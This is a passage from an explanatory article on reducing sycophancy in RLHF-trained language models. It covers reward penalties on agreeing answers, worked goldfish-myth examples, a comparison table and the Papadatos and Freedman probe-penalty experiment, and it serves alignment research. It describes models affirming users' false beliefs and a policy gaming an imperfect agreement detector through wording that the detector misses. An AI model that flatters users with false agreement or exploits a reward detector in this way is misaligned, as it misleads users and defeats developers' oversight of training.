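Wrong predictions can reverse the result. Suppose the raters who choose the correction expect most people to also reject the myth, and predict that only 40% will choose it, while everyone else predicts 80%. The average prediction is then 68%, and the rule selects the myth because 71% actually chose it. The rule can also select a fringe belief. If 10% of people hold the belief and the average prediction is 5%, it is surprisingly popular whether or not it is true.

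*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) tested a variant of this method using marks from three AI models. The variant picked the mark with the most weight in the models' averaged predictions. It did not compare those predictions with the actual votes, which is the step that allows a minority to win.

### Penalizing agreement in the reward

Developers can also leave the labels alone and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues require that, on prompts where the user states a false belief, the trained policy agree no more often than the base policy did. Among the policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy ordinary training would produce.

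Their Theorem 6 shows that there is exactly one such policy, and that developers can reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer. As before, m₁ and m₀ are the average exponential weights of the agreeing and correcting answers:

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, and the penalty divides them by exp(βλ). The formula comes from setting these two factors equal, which returns the odds to their original value. The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, so the reward still determines which agreeing answers, and which corrections, become more common.

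With one affirming and one correcting answer about goldfish, m₁ is exp(0.91β) and m₀ is 1, so the penalty is 0.91 at any optimization pressure. At β = 3, it lowers the myth's share from 94% to the original 50%. When answers vary in quality, the penalty can differ greatly from the average reward gap. In the earlier example where one affirming answer in ten called goldfish a kind of plant, the average gap was −0.06, but keeping the myth's share from rising at β = 3 requires a penalty of 0.58.

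The penalty prevents an increase in false answers but doesn't make the answers true, so if the base policy affirmed the myth 80% of the time, the corrected one would too. The penalty also applies only when the user states the false belief. At β = 3, a policy that started evenly split would affirm the myth to half of the users who assert it, but to 94% of those who simply ask how long goldfish remember things.

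The developer has to know which beliefs are false. The next table compares several corrections for users who state claims that the raters consider 80% likely to be true, when 80% of those claims are in fact true. The base policy is evenly split.

| Correction to the reward | Affirms true / false claims at β = 3 | Correct at β = 3 | Affirms true / false claims at β = 25 | Correct at β = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
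| None | 99% / 94% | 80% | 100% / 100% | 80% |
| Penalty of 0.91 on false claims only | 99% / 50% | 89% | 100% / 50% | 90% |
| Penalty of 0.91 on all claims | 86% / 50% | 79% | 100% / 50% | 90% |
| Prior of 1.39 subtracted on all claims | 60% / 19% | 65% | 97% / 0% | 98% |

Subtracting the prior does best under strong optimization and doesn't require knowing which claims are false. But it needs an accurate estimate of the prior, because optimization amplifies errors in the correction as well as errors in the labels. If the developer estimated the raters' prior at 83% when it was actually 80%, the policy at β = 25 would affirm only 19% of true claims.

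Shapira and colleagues note that a separate penalty for each prompt would take too many resources at scale and might not work on new prompts. They suggest a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising, though agreement can still rise on particular prompts. Suppose half of the prompts have a gap of 0.91 and half have none. At β = 3, a shared penalty of 0.46 keeps average agreement at 50%, but agreement rises to 80% on the first half and falls to 20% on the second.

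The penalty also needs a detector that recognizes agreement. Users often only hint at their beliefs, and answers can support a belief through which facts they include, so Shapira and colleagues expect any practical detector to make mistakes that training could exploit. Suppose the detector misses one in ten answers that affirm the goldfish myth. With the penalty of 0.91, the policy still affirms the myth 71% of the time at β = 3 and 91% at β = 5, mostly in wording that the detector misses.

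### An early test of the penalty

Shapira and colleagues have not tested their correction, but they cite an earlier experiment as evidence for a single penalty. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activations, to recognize sycophantic answers. They used about 400 examples, and the probe correctly classified 94% of those held out. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward.

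A sycophancy probe needs to distinguish agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. One set of training examples contained opinion questions, and the researchers labelled every agreement with the user as sycophantic. A probe trained on this set alone would learn to penalize all agreement, even with someone who says the earth is round. The researchers therefore added film reviews that the user described correctly or incorrectly, and in these examples they labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

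One test of the penalty used best-of-N sampling, with up to 32 answers per prompt. A language model commented on 300 poems for a user who said they really liked the poem, said they really disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged how far the user's opinion changed the tone of the comments. As N increased, this effect grew under the original reward from UltraRM, a model trained partly on human preferences, but shrank when the penalty was added.

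A smaller test on 100 poems used Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on AI preferences. Its original reward already reduced sycophancy as N increased, and the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that the lack of direct human bias in the training data might explain the difference, but Starling-RM was also smaller, and the AI that supplied its labels was somewhat sycophantic.

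These results show that a penalty can work under best-of-N selection, which is a milder test than training a policy to maximize the corrected reward. A policy in training has many more chances to find answers that the probe misjudges, and Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle. The probe's training data also included similar requests for comments on poems. Since no comment on a poem is simply true or false, the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would make a chatbot more likely to correct a factual belief. Papadatos and Freedman left the effect on overall answer quality for later work.
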